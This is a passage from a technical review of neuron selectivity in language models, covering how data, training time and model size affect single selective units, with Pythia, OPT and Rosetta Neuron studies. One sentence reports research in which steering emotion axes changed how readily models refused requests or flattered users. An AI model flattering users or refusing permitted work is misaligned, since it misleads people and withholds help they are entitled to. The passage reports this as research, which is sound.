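Besides widening a network, engineers can add data in the form of more labelled examples for the probe, a larger corpus for the language model, or longer training. Some measure levels off in each case, but researchers have rarely checked whether the selectivity of single units does.

### Labelled examples on Yelp

Radford and colleagues tested their network on 598,000 Yelp reviews. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and each further tenfold increase in labels added only about 0.3 points. With all the labels, the probe reached 95.22 per cent. A linear classifier on weighted word counts scored 93.66, and one on the 500,000 most frequent sequences of up to five words scored 95.64.

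A single sentiment unit could explain why ten labels were almost enough on Yelp, as it could for the few labels needed on the Treebank. The later gain of little more than one point would then come mostly from the other 4,095 units. That gain is not far from the 0.58-point gap on IMDB. This is a guess, because the researchers don't report how well the sentiment unit alone did on Yelp.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" offers three explanations for this "capacity ceiling". First, the network was trained only on product reviews, so it may not have learned what matters in reviews of businesses, such as hospitality and location. Second, it worked byte by byte and relied mostly on the last few sentences of a long review. Third, a linear probe on fixed units eventually stops improving with more data, while a model trained for the task can continue to improve. But the classifier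 that outperformed the probe was also linear, so the limit must come from the 4,096 fixed inputs rather than from linearity. The second explanation is easy to test by averaging the units over the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest did this on IMDB, accuracy rose by about half a point, slightly more than the probe's 0.42-point shortfall on Yelp.

All three explanations concern what a probe can read from a finished network, not what a larger Amazon corpus would have added.

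### Agreement in 125 networks

Measuring the effect of the corpus requires retraining the language model. In *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, Van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019) trained 125 two-layer word-level LSTMs, with 100 to 1,600 units per layer, on 2 to 80 million words of Wikipedia. They used five samples of text for each combination of layer size and corpus size. They trained every network until it stopped improving, whereas in Denk's experiments a small corpus also meant a short training run.

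They then tested whether each network preferred grammatical sentences such as "the author next to the guards has books" to versions with "have". They compared groups of networks using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the results favour a difference between two groups over no difference. A factor above 10 is strong evidence of a difference, and one below 1 favours no difference.

| Corpus (million words) | Bayes factor | Units per layer | Bayes factor |
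|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 5,508.8 | 100 to 200 | 768.5 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.1 | 200 to 400 | 63.5 |
| 20 to 40 | 12.9 | 400 to 800 | 0.2 |
| 40 to 80 | 0.2 | 800 to 1,600 | 0.1 |

Widening the networks beyond 400 units per layer did not help. With larger corpora, accuracy seems to stop improving at 10 million words, then improves again between 20 and 40 million. Each comparison between corpus sizes pools networks of every width, and the spread in accuracy can hide a small gain. The largest samples also overlap heavily, since any two samples of 80 million words from the 103-million-word source text share at least 57 million.

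The averages also combine constructions that behaved differently. When the verb directly followed its subject, accuracy was 95.6 per cent with 2 million words and above 99 per cent with 10 million. Agreement across a prepositional phrase kept improving with more text. Accuracy levelled off at around 70 per cent in sentences like "the movies the security guard has are good". Accuracy on reflexive pronouns across a relative clause stayed between 61 and 76 per cent, regardless of the corpus or model width.

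Van Schijndel and colleagues also estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every doubling of the corpus removes the same fraction $r$ of the remaining errors. Getting from an error rate $e_0$ at $N_0$ words to a target $e^*$ then takes

$$k=\frac{\ln(e^*/e_0)}{\ln(1-r)}\ \text{doublings, or}\ N=2^kN_0\ \text{words}$$

If $r$ is calculated from the step between 20 and 40 million words, every construction still below human accuracy would need more than 10 billion words to reach it. This estimate is very sensitive to $r$. Halving the error rate takes about 96 times as much text if each doubling removes 10 per cent of the errors, but nearly 12,000 times as much if it removes 5 per cent. For one type of relative clause, the projection is 40 billion words based on the step from 20 to 40 million, but 20 quadrillion based on the next step. The experiment gives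 good evidence of diminishing returns over the range it covers, but little idea of where those returns would end.

The results for these 125 networks also cover only their behaviour. Lakretz and colleagues found their number units in a network with 650 units per layer, well above the width at which accuracy stopped improving. Networks wider than 400 units might contain cleaner number units, or more copies of them, without making fewer mistakes. Ablating units one at a time in all 125 networks would show whether the wider ones do.

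### Storing examples or features

Why might a feature need a minimum amount of text before a network represents it at all? One possible answer comes from a toy model by Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. Their artificial inputs have 10,000 features, each of which is zero with probability $S=0.999$, so an average input contains about ten. The network compresses an input $x$ into two hidden units and tries to restore it:

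$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Every network was trained for 50,000 updates, and each update used the entire training set, so a larger dataset did not mean more updates.

When the dataset was small, the network memorised it, placing each training example at its own corner of a regular polygon in the plane of the two hidden units. When the dataset was large, the network represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and mostly left out the rest. The loss on new inputs was highest at intermediate dataset sizes.

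In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn tested what determines the dataset size at which the network switches. Changing the penalty on large weights had no effect, but changing how often features occur did. The switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times, or $T(1-S)\approx 10$, where $T$ is the number of examples. This rule is approximate. Henighan and colleagues saw the switch at about 5,000 examples (5 appearances per feature), while Jermyn saw it at 20,000 (20 appearances) in what he believed was the same setup.

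A later correction, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), weakens the rule further by attributing the confusing results at intermediate sizes to poor optimisation. When the researchers tried a range of learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, or about 500 appearances of each feature. As the dataset grew, the network went from storing single examples to storing clusters of similar ones. The threshold therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the data.

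This can't easily explain Denk's failure to find a sentiment unit with 0.2 million reviews. Most reviews express some sentiment, so the feature appeared far more than 500 times, and the network trained on each review only once, so it had little chance to memorise them. The toy model fits rare features better, or small corpora that a network trains on repeatedly. The large gain in agreement between 2 and 10 million words could be an example, though Van Schijndel and colleagues didn't test for memorisation.

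The toy model also doesn't explain why a feature would get a unit of its own, since its five features share two units even with plenty of data. It does suggest that duplicated text can displace features. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, that example took the place of one of the five features.

### The German neuron

With longer training, a model can learn to use features it already detects. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed a neuron that detects German text across checkpoints of Pythia-70M. At each checkpoint, they fitted a threshold on the neuron's activation to separate German from English. They also fixed the neuron at its average value on English text and measured how much worse the model predicted German.

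The neuron, number 669 in layer 3, reached an F1 score of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent at checkpoint 20, but by over 10 per cent at checkpoint 100. The neuron became much more important to the model while its accuracy as a detector hardly changed.

The German neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens and also feeds later neurons that complete particular German three-token sequences. At around checkpoint 10, the model could already predict most of the sequences the researchers selected, well before it relied on the neuron for them. By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences.

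Quirke and colleagues were puzzled that this dependence brought no visible improvement in predicting the sequences. They suggest that the German neuron reduces interference by keeping the later neurons from responding to similar text in other languages. If so, the benefit could appear on text in other languages, and testing only the selected German sequences would miss it. The sequences also exaggerate the neuron's general importance, because the researchers chose them for their dependence on it.

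Altogether, 229 neurons reached an F1 score above 0.85 at some checkpoint. Most lost their accuracy between checkpoints 10 and 15, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. A count of accurate German neurons would therefore have peaked early and then fallen, even as the most important one became more accurate. The peak came during the learning-rate warm-up, when updates were still getting larger, so the schedule may partly explain it.

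### Checkpoint studies of neurons

More recent work suggests that this order of events is not limited to German. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of Pythia-410M. They counted an example as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. No model had reached 2 per cent by step 512. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B scored 99.0 per cent and the median Pythia-410M run scored 96.9 per cent. Both figures were slightly lower at the end of training.

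The researchers ranked the neurons at the subject by their estimated effect on subject-verb agreement. They then counted how many of the top neurons it took to account for at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. They tested this in two ways, by replacing the neurons' values with averages and by swapping in values from the other sentence of the pair. The number of neurons needed generally fell after the model had learned agreement and levelled off about halfway through training, although it rose substantially in two runs.

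In Pythia-1B, the number of neurons that mattered was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers tested only neuron counts that were powers of two and interpolated between them. It is clearer which neurons mattered. All 21 from step 18,000 were among the 42 from step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. Yao and colleagues found a stable core of neurons, even though the attention heads that carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb changed during training.

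*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different model, OpenCoder-1.5B. It followed 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for", through two trillion tokens of training. For each construct, it selected the 7,373 neurons (5 per cent) that responded most. For the 16 constructs whose grammar helps determine a later token, the loss at most of the relevant positions stopped falling within the first 4 per cent of training. But for all 169 constructs, the set of neurons was still changing at the last checkpoint.

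Wilam showed that this change was more than measurement noise. Two independent sets of prompts for the same construct gave sets of neurons that differed by about 16 per cent. Beyond this noise, about 30 per cent of a set changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps late in training, down from 40 per cent earlier. Of the neurons that left a set, 57 per cent returned to it, compared with 17 per cent of matched neurons, so the sets seem to draw on a lasting pool of neurons.

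The study also reports that the model depended more and more on these neurons as training continued. At 4 billion tokens, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing random neurons did. This difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end. The first increase is fairly convincing, since the number of constructs for which removing the chosen neurons raised the loss more than removing any random set rose from 2 to 8. The later increase is less certain, because that number was still 8 at the end and the intervals for the last two figures overlap widely.

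The two studies can both be right because they define their sets differently. A few dozen neurons chosen for their causal effect may persist while a set of thousands, chosen by how strongly they respond, keeps changing. The smaller sets are more relevant to the question of single selective units. Wilam also tried stricter cuts, down to the top 1 per cent, but even that cut leaves about 1,475 neurons per construct.

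Several other measures rise early and then flatten. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activations closely match those of neurons in independently trained copies of the model. Such neurons made up 4.74 per cent of the total a quarter of the way through training, 5.56 per cent halfway and 5.71 per cent at three quarters. The second gain was less than a fifth of the first, and more than 80 per cent of these neurons still qualified at the next checkpoint. But two models can share a polysemantic neuron, so the count doesn't directly measure selectivity.

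*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) followed neurons whose values are distributed far from a bell curve and which seem to matter for syntax. They became distinct within about 50 billion training tokens and changed less afterwards. Their development correlated with the models' grammatical accuracy, but this is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise early and then flatten will correlate. The study also chose the neurons by their distribution at the final checkpoint, so it excluded any that were distinctive early but not at the end.

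*TopK Language Models* (2025) comes closest to measuring selectivity directly, though in models that allow only a limited number of units to be active at once. It computes the entropy of the tokens that activate each unit, which is low when a unit responds to only a few tokens. The lowest values fell during training, so the most selective units became more selective. During the first thousand steps, one unit responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. In ordinary language models, *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) also describes a gradual differentiation of neurons that strongly influence the prediction of rare tokens.

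### Sparsity and loss level off at different times

Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, asked how many neurons a model needs for a given token. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and measured the activation ratio, the share of neurons that remain in use after one skips as many weak ones as possible without raising perplexity by more than 1 per cent. As the number of training tokens $D$ grew, this ratio approached a limit $A_0$, but in opposite directions for two common choices of the function $\phi$ in the MLP:

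$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(D)=e^{-cD^{\alpha}+b}+A_0,\qquad A_{\text{SiLU}}(D)=A_0-\frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}$$

The constants $b$, $c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted separately for each model. As training went on, models with ReLU used fewer neurons per token, while models with SiLU, a smoother function that lets some negative values through, used more. In a larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters and nearly 800 billion training tokens, the share of neurons used per token was approaching a limit of 6.48 per cent.

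The activation ratio took much longer to settle than the loss. Luo and colleagues conclude that neurons keep specialising after the loss has almost stopped changing, and propose using sparsity to monitor this. The difference in timing is useful evidence that a model's internals can change while its loss barely changes. But sparsity is a doubtful measure of specialisation. By that measure, neurons in the SiLU models would become less specialised with training, although those models performed about as well. A neuron can also be active on few tokens and still respond to several unrelated features.

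### Measuring a plateau in selectivity

A plateau in interpretability has to be measured separately, because loss, probe accuracy and the model's dependence on a unit can level off at different times. For one feature, a natural measure is the accuracy $a(N)$ of the best single unit in a model trained on $N$ tokens. Researchers should choose the unit afresh for each model, using different texts from the ones used to score it. If they instead tracked the unit that is best at the end, they would mistake a change in which unit is best for an improvement in selectivity.

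Accuracy has a ceiling, so it can flatten while the unit still improves. The separation $d$ between the unit's two bell curves, used earlier for the sentiment unit, avoids this problem. Solving $a=\Phi(d/2)$ for $d$ gives

$$d(N)=2\,\Phi^{-1}(a(N))$$

A two-point increase in accuracy, from 97 to 99 per cent, raises selectivity, $d$, from 3.8 to 4.7. The gain from doubling the training text from $N$ to $2N$ is $d(2N)-d(N)$. Selectivity has reached a plateau if, across repeated runs, this gain stays below a value that the researchers fixed in advance as too small to matter.

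Failing to detect an improvement does not show that more data has stopped helping. In the agreement study, someone who stopped at 20 million words would have seen no gain from the last doubling and missed the gain from the next. Conversely, a test can be too weak to recognise a plateau. Wilam's study checked for this by inserting artificial plateaus into the measured curves. Its method found over 99 per cent of the abrupt ones, but none of the gradual ones that began at a trillion tokens or later.

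Studies should measure the single-unit gap alongside $d$, because a feature can become harder to find in any one unit even after the accuracy of a probe on all units has levelled off. This would happen if, for example, the probe on all units stayed at 92 per cent while the best unit fell from 91 to 85. Pythia's public checkpoints are enough to look for this pattern over the course of training, but not to separate the effect of the corpus from that of training time.

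## Selective neurons in transformers of different sizes

Larger transformers appear to have more selective neurons, but these neurons make up a smaller share of the total. The best evidence comes from Dravid and colleagues, who compared four families of language models in 2026. Several surveys from 2023 had already compared neurons in small and large models. Their results seem to disagree, mostly because some concern the number of selective neurons and others concern their share of the total.

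### Probes on seven sizes of Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. These included the language of a passage, programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, such as their occupation. Each probe could use at most $k$ neurons from one layer. The researchers reduced $k$ from 256 to 1, each time keeping the neurons with the largest weights and refitting. They then took the F1 score of the best layer in each model and averaged it over features of the same kind.

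On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models, but the trend varied by kind of feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. Results for parts of speech and compound words changed little with size. For some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing a model's size has two opposing effects. Larger models learn rarer features, so a fact about a person may get its own neuron only above a certain size, whereas even a small model has learned the parts of speech. But a larger model can also split one neuron's role among several, so that a neuron for words in capitals may be replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalized for emphasis online. A one-neuron probe for capitals then does worse,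 although each new neuron is more selective than the old one. Precision and recall can help reveal this, because a neuron for abbreviations would have high precision, rarely responding to lower-case words, but low recall, missing most other capitals.

Taking the best layer slightly favours large models because they have more layers, and so more chances to score well by luck. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and Pythia-6.9B has 32. This matters little for neurons with near-perfect scores, but it could produce a small upward trend with model size among mediocre ones.

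The results for compound words may not measure selectivity. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that separated a phrase such as "social security" almost perfectly from other phrases containing one of its words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. A probe dataset that contains only close alternatives can therefore make a polysemantic neuron look selective. In Pythia-1B, three such neurons together identified "social security" almost perfectly, because few other phrases activated all three.

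Neurons for whole contexts, such as French text or code written in Go, held up better in this wider test, but the larger model depended on them much less. Fixing one French neuron at zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model and by 0.2 per cent in the largest. The effect shrank 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 44-fold. The near match could be a coincidence, since each loss figure comes from a single neuron, but the decline agrees with the ablations of agent neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia.

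### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studies OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. It records only whether each neuron is active. This suits OPT because its neurons use ReLU, so they output exactly zero when inactive.

Voita and colleagues call a neuron dead if it never activates on a large and varied collection of texts. In some early layers of the largest model they studied, more than 70 per cent of the neurons were dead. Many of the other neurons in the early layers detected particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Larger models had more dead neurons and more token detectors.

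A neuron can look dead because its feature is very rare. If a feature occurs once in $M$ tokens, a sample of $n$ tokens misses it with a probability of about $e^{-n/M}$. A neuron for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would have a 90 per cent chance of looking dead in a sample of 100 million. Some neurons that look dead may therefore be extremely selective. This seems unlikely to explain most of the dead neurons in a layer where 70 per cent look dead, but a count of active neurons can miss the most specialised ones.

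Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose activity depends mainly on a token's position in the text. In smaller models, sets of these neurons mark ranges of positions. The neurons become less prominent as models grow, and larger models represent position less explicitly.

### Sentiment as a direction

Much of the work on sentiment in transformers looks for a direction in the model's activations instead of a single neuron. A direction is a vector $v$ of length 1, and the amount of sentiment in an activation vector $h$ is the weighted sum $h\cdot v$. A sentiment unit is the special case in which $v$ has only one nonzero entry. This case has no special importance in the residual stream, because the axes there are arbitrary.

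Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text in a range of models. To test whether a model uses such a direction, one can remove it from the activations:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. An accuracy of 90 per cent, for example, would fall to about 60 per cent. Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of this loss, so the model evidently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. The sentiment unit of 2017 may have done something similar when its value dropped further at the end of an unfavourable sentence.

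This is stronger causal evidence than most studies of single sentiment neurons provide, but it doesn't show whether any one neuron would classify reviews well on its own. A direction in the residual stream could get its value from one MLP neuron or from thousands. Tigges and colleagues report that a small subset of attention heads and neurons plays a part, but that finding doesn't settle the question.

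*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) describes recent studies of models such as Llama and Qwen that found two main axes of emotion, one for how pleasant an emotion is and one for how intense it is. In one of these studies, shifting the activations along the axes changed how readily a model refused requests or flattered the user.

### Written explanations of neurons

Probes can find only the features a researcher thought of in advance. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) avoided this limit by having a second language model describe each neuron. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that this second model receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what activates it. To score the explanation, a model predicts the activations from the explanation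 alone, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real values.

OpenAI's post "Language models can explain neurons in language models" announced explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The average score rose with the ability of the model that wrote the explanations, although even GPT-4 did worse than people. A score therefore depends on the explaining model as well as the neuron. If neurons in a larger model score lower with the same explaining model, they may be more polysemantic, or they may respond to features too specialised for that model to identify.

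In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron responds to all and only the texts that mention the stated concept, and whether it has a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

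### Matching neurons between models

Dravid and colleagues looked for Rosetta Neurons, which are neurons whose activations match those of a neuron in an independently trained model. Selecting neurons this way required neither a list of features nor written explanations. They reason that a neuron dominated by one common feature should recur in other models, while a neuron that mixes many features probably mixes them differently in each model.

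They matched the neurons of two models as follows:

1. Run both models on the same text, about 10 million tokens from The Pile, a public corpus that includes web pages, books, scientific papers and code.
2. Cut the text only where both models have a boundary between tokens, since different models split words differently. Average each neuron's activation within each piece.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between every neuron $u$ of the first model and every neuron $v$ of the second:

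$$r(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{m_t^u-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{m_t^v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

4. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

Here $m_t^u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ on piece $t$, $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $N$ is the number of pieces. There are about 275 billion such correlations between two models with 524,000 neurons each. Matching the largest models took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

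The rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can match even if they are only weakly correlated. If all the correlations between two models with $n$ neurons each were independent random numbers, any given pair would have the highest correlation in both its row and its column with probability $1/(2n-1)$. The $n^2$ pairs would then produce about $n/2$ matches, covering half of each model's neurons, and the number of matches would grow with model size.

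Two controls show that noise doesn't explain the results. Dravid and colleagues applied the same procedure to untrained networks with random weights, using three random seeds, and found few matches and no consistent growth with size. They also shuffled the text positions for one of two trained models, which preserves each neuron's range of activations but destroys the correspondence between the models. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained at each size, which is far fewer than $n/2$, presumably because the correlations are not independent and many neurons share the same best match.

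### The number and the share of shared neurons

Dravid and colleagues compared models of similar size from Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of Rosetta Neurons $R$ grew as a power of the average number of neurons $x$ in the two models:

$$R=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \frac{R}{x}=c\,x^{\alpha-1}$$

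The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. Because $\alpha$ is positive but less than 1, the number of shared neurons grows while their fraction of the total shrinks. The table gives the resulting changes for a tenfold increase in neurons and a fiftyfold increase, roughly the range of the study.

| Exponent | Number, 10 times the neurons | Share, 10 times the neurons | Number, 50 times the neurons | Share, 50 times the neurons |
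|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 | × 7.1 | × 0.14 |
| 0.6 | × 4.0 | × 0.40 | × 10.5 | × 0.21 |
| 0.7 | × 5.0 | × 0.50 | × 15.5 | × 0.31 |

Dravid and colleagues explain the law with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The pattern also held when they counted only neurons shared by three model families. When they compared Pythia with OPT and allowed matches among each neuron's several best partners, they found more pairs but similar exponents.

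The fits are close, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, but some use few points. The comparison of Pythia with GPT-2 covers only three model sizes, that of OPT with Qwen2.5 five, and that of Pythia with OPT six. Almost any smooth growth looks like a straight line through three points on logarithmic axes. The evidence that the number grows more slowly than model size is therefore stronger than the evidence for an exact power law that continues beyond 30 billion parameters.

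Dead neurons could account for part of the fall in the fraction of shared neurons. A dead neuron's activation never varies, so it can't correlate with anything, but it still counts towards the total. If larger OPT models have more dead neurons, the fraction would fall even if it stayed constant among active neurons. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the comparison of Pythia and GPT-2, which doesn't involve OPT, has an exponent in the same range.

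Splitting could also lower the count. Suppose one model has a single neuron for capitals and the other has five, each more specialised. At most one of the five can match it, so the other four probably count as unshared even if they are highly selective. The looser matching rule should recover some such cases, and the similar exponents suggest that these cases don't drive the trend.

### Selectivity measured from output weights

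Since two models can also share a polysemantic neuron, Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity separately. They compared each neuron's output weights with the vector that the model uses to predict each token in its vocabulary, and computed the cosine similarity for every token. If $s$ stands for these similarities, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their excess kurtosis is

$$K=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]-3$$

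Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few tokens stand far apart from the rest. In the simplified case where a neuron's output weights align equally with a fraction $p$ of the tokens and not at all with the others, the excess kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p))-6$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a neuron that promotes 50 of them has an excess kurtosis of 995, and one that promotes 5,000 has an excess kurtosis of about 5.

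In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average kurtosis of the Rosetta Neurons increased with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero. Dravid and colleagues call this separation the Neuron Polarization Effect. However, the average doesn't show how many neurons changed. By the figures above, one neuron with a kurtosis of 995 raises the average of a hundred neurons by about 10.

Kurtosis also depends only on how many tokens a neuron promotes, not on whether they have anything in common. A neuron that promotes 25 French words and 25 chemical terms can have the same kurtosis as one that promotes 50 French words. And a neuron can be selective in its input without favouring a small set of output tokens, for example if it detects German text and passes that information to later neurons. High kurtosis is therefore a reasonable sign of selectivity in neurons that act directly on the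 prediction, but low kurtosis is weak evidence against selectivity.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, provide some support for the measure. They compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. This test is partly circular, because the concept neurons also stand out for the coherent sets of tokens they promote. But ablating the concept neurons also made the models worse at producing knowledge about those concepts, so the neurons do more than promote related tokens.

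Dravid and colleagues again found exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 in image models. To test selectivity in these models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The proportion of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged to have such a feature rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 was 79 per cent accurate at predicting which of ten new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

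The DINOv3 family of image models did not follow the law. Its training kept certain statistics of the internal representations close to their values from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect this changed how the neurons organise features. If so, the growth of shared neurons depends on the training method as well as size.

### More neurons for code and mathematics

The Rosetta Neurons of larger models also respond to more specialised text. For each neuron, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages from The Pile that activated it most and sorted them into five categories by source. They then divided each category's share of these passages by its share of all tokens. A value of 1 means the category appears among the top passages in proportion to its size.

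In both Pythia and Qwen2.5, code and mathematics became increasingly over-represented as the models grew. In Pythia, general prose and conversation declined. Three random samples of 1,000 neurons that were not Rosetta Neurons showed no such shift. All Pythia sizes trained on the same text, so the larger models had not seen more code.

This agrees with the probing results of Gurnee and colleagues, in which programming languages were among the features that needed fewer neurons in larger models. The mathematics result is narrower than the category's name implies, because all of the category's text comes from one collection, DM Mathematics. Scientific papers, including mathematical ones, belong to another category. DM Mathematics consists of short, automatically generated exercises, so a neuron could respond to their format without tracking mathematics in general.

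The shift also makes the rise in kurtosis harder to interpret. A neuron for one programming language probably promotes fewer tokens than one for ordinary prose. If the shared population includes more such neurons in larger models, its average kurtosis can rise even if no existing type of neuron becomes more selective. Comparing the selectivity of one neuron type, such as the French neuron, across all the Pythia models could separate the two effects.

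### A neuron for JavaScript

Dravid and colleagues tested one neuron in more detail. They looked for Rosetta Neurons in Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript in The Pile and chose the one with the strongest average response, unit 11168 in layer 16. For comparison, they used the same rule to choose a neuron in layer 16 with no match in OPT.

They then used each neuron to search CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages, in which JavaScript makes up about 6 per cent of the text. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They trained GPT-2 further on these functions and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

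| Functions chosen by | F1 for JavaScript | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | n/a | 6.73 |
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta Neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The Rosetta Neuron recovered nearly all the JavaScript. The unmatched neuron did little better than chance, although its top passages in The Pile had also looked like JavaScript. It responded to web programming more broadly, including PHP, which may explain why its selection still improved GPT-2 more than a random selection did. A neuron's strongest activations can therefore give the wrong idea of its overall behaviour.

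The experiment is convincing evidence about this neuron because the researchers chose it on one corpus and tested it on another. It is weaker evidence about Rosetta Neurons in general, since it compares only one of each kind. The researchers also searched the whole model for a Rosetta Neuron but only a single layer for an unmatched one, so a better unmatched JavaScript neuron may exist elsewhere in the model. CodeSearchNet contains only six languages, and TypeScript is not one of them, so a neuron that confused JavaScript with this close relative would have scored just as well.

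### Whether the surveys conflict

Most of the apparent conflict between the surveys disappears if the number of selective neurons grows with model size while their share falls. Suppose a model with 40,000 neurons has 4,000 selective ones, and the number of selective neurons grows as the total number of neurons to the power 0.6. A model with 2 million neurons would then have about 42,000 selective ones, and their share would fall from 10 to 2.1 per cent. If explanations of selective neurons scored 0.8 on average and those of other neurons 0.1, the average over all neurons would fall from 0.17 to 0.11. A researcher who sampled neurons at random would therefore find the larger model harder to interpret, even though someone searching for the best neuron for each feature would have about ten times as many good candidates.

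The probes of Gurnee and colleagues pick the best neurons for each feature, so their gains for programming languages and facts are compatible with a falling share of selective neurons. In OPT, token detectors and dead neurons can both become more numerous with scale because a larger model has room for more of each. Only an average over all neurons, such as an average explanation score, should follow the share of selective neurons.

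Gurnee and colleagues found that a few simple features were less concentrated in larger models, whereas another study found that Rosetta Neurons became more selective on average. The two studies examined different sets of neurons, and splitting could explain both results, since it spreads a broad feature over several more specialised neurons. But neither study followed individual features closely enough across model sizes to show that this happened.

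These results don't show how the number of selective neurons depends on the training corpus, because every Pythia model was trained on the same one. The closest evidence is that the share of universal neurons rose during training in the GPT-2 study described earlier. Longer training and larger model size may therefore change the share in opposite directions, though the two studies matched neurons by different rules.

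### Describing neurons from their weights

Newer methods try to describe all of a neuron's functions instead of deciding whether it has only one. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weights into several directions without running the model on any text. They applied it to models with gated MLPs, a common design in current transformers:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{in}}x)\right)$$

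Each neuron in such a layer has two vectors of input weights, one in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and one in $W_{\text{in}}$, and a vector of output weights in $W_{\text{out}}$. For any one of these vectors, $w$, ROTATE searches for a nearby vector $v$ of the same length that has a high kurtosis over the vocabulary. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda\log\left(1+K(v)\right)+1-\frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}$$

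where $\lambda$ sets the balance between high kurtosis and closeness to the original weights. After each search, the method excludes the tokens that contributed most to the kurtosis and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. A neuron that responds to both legal terms and cooking, for instance, should have a channel for each.

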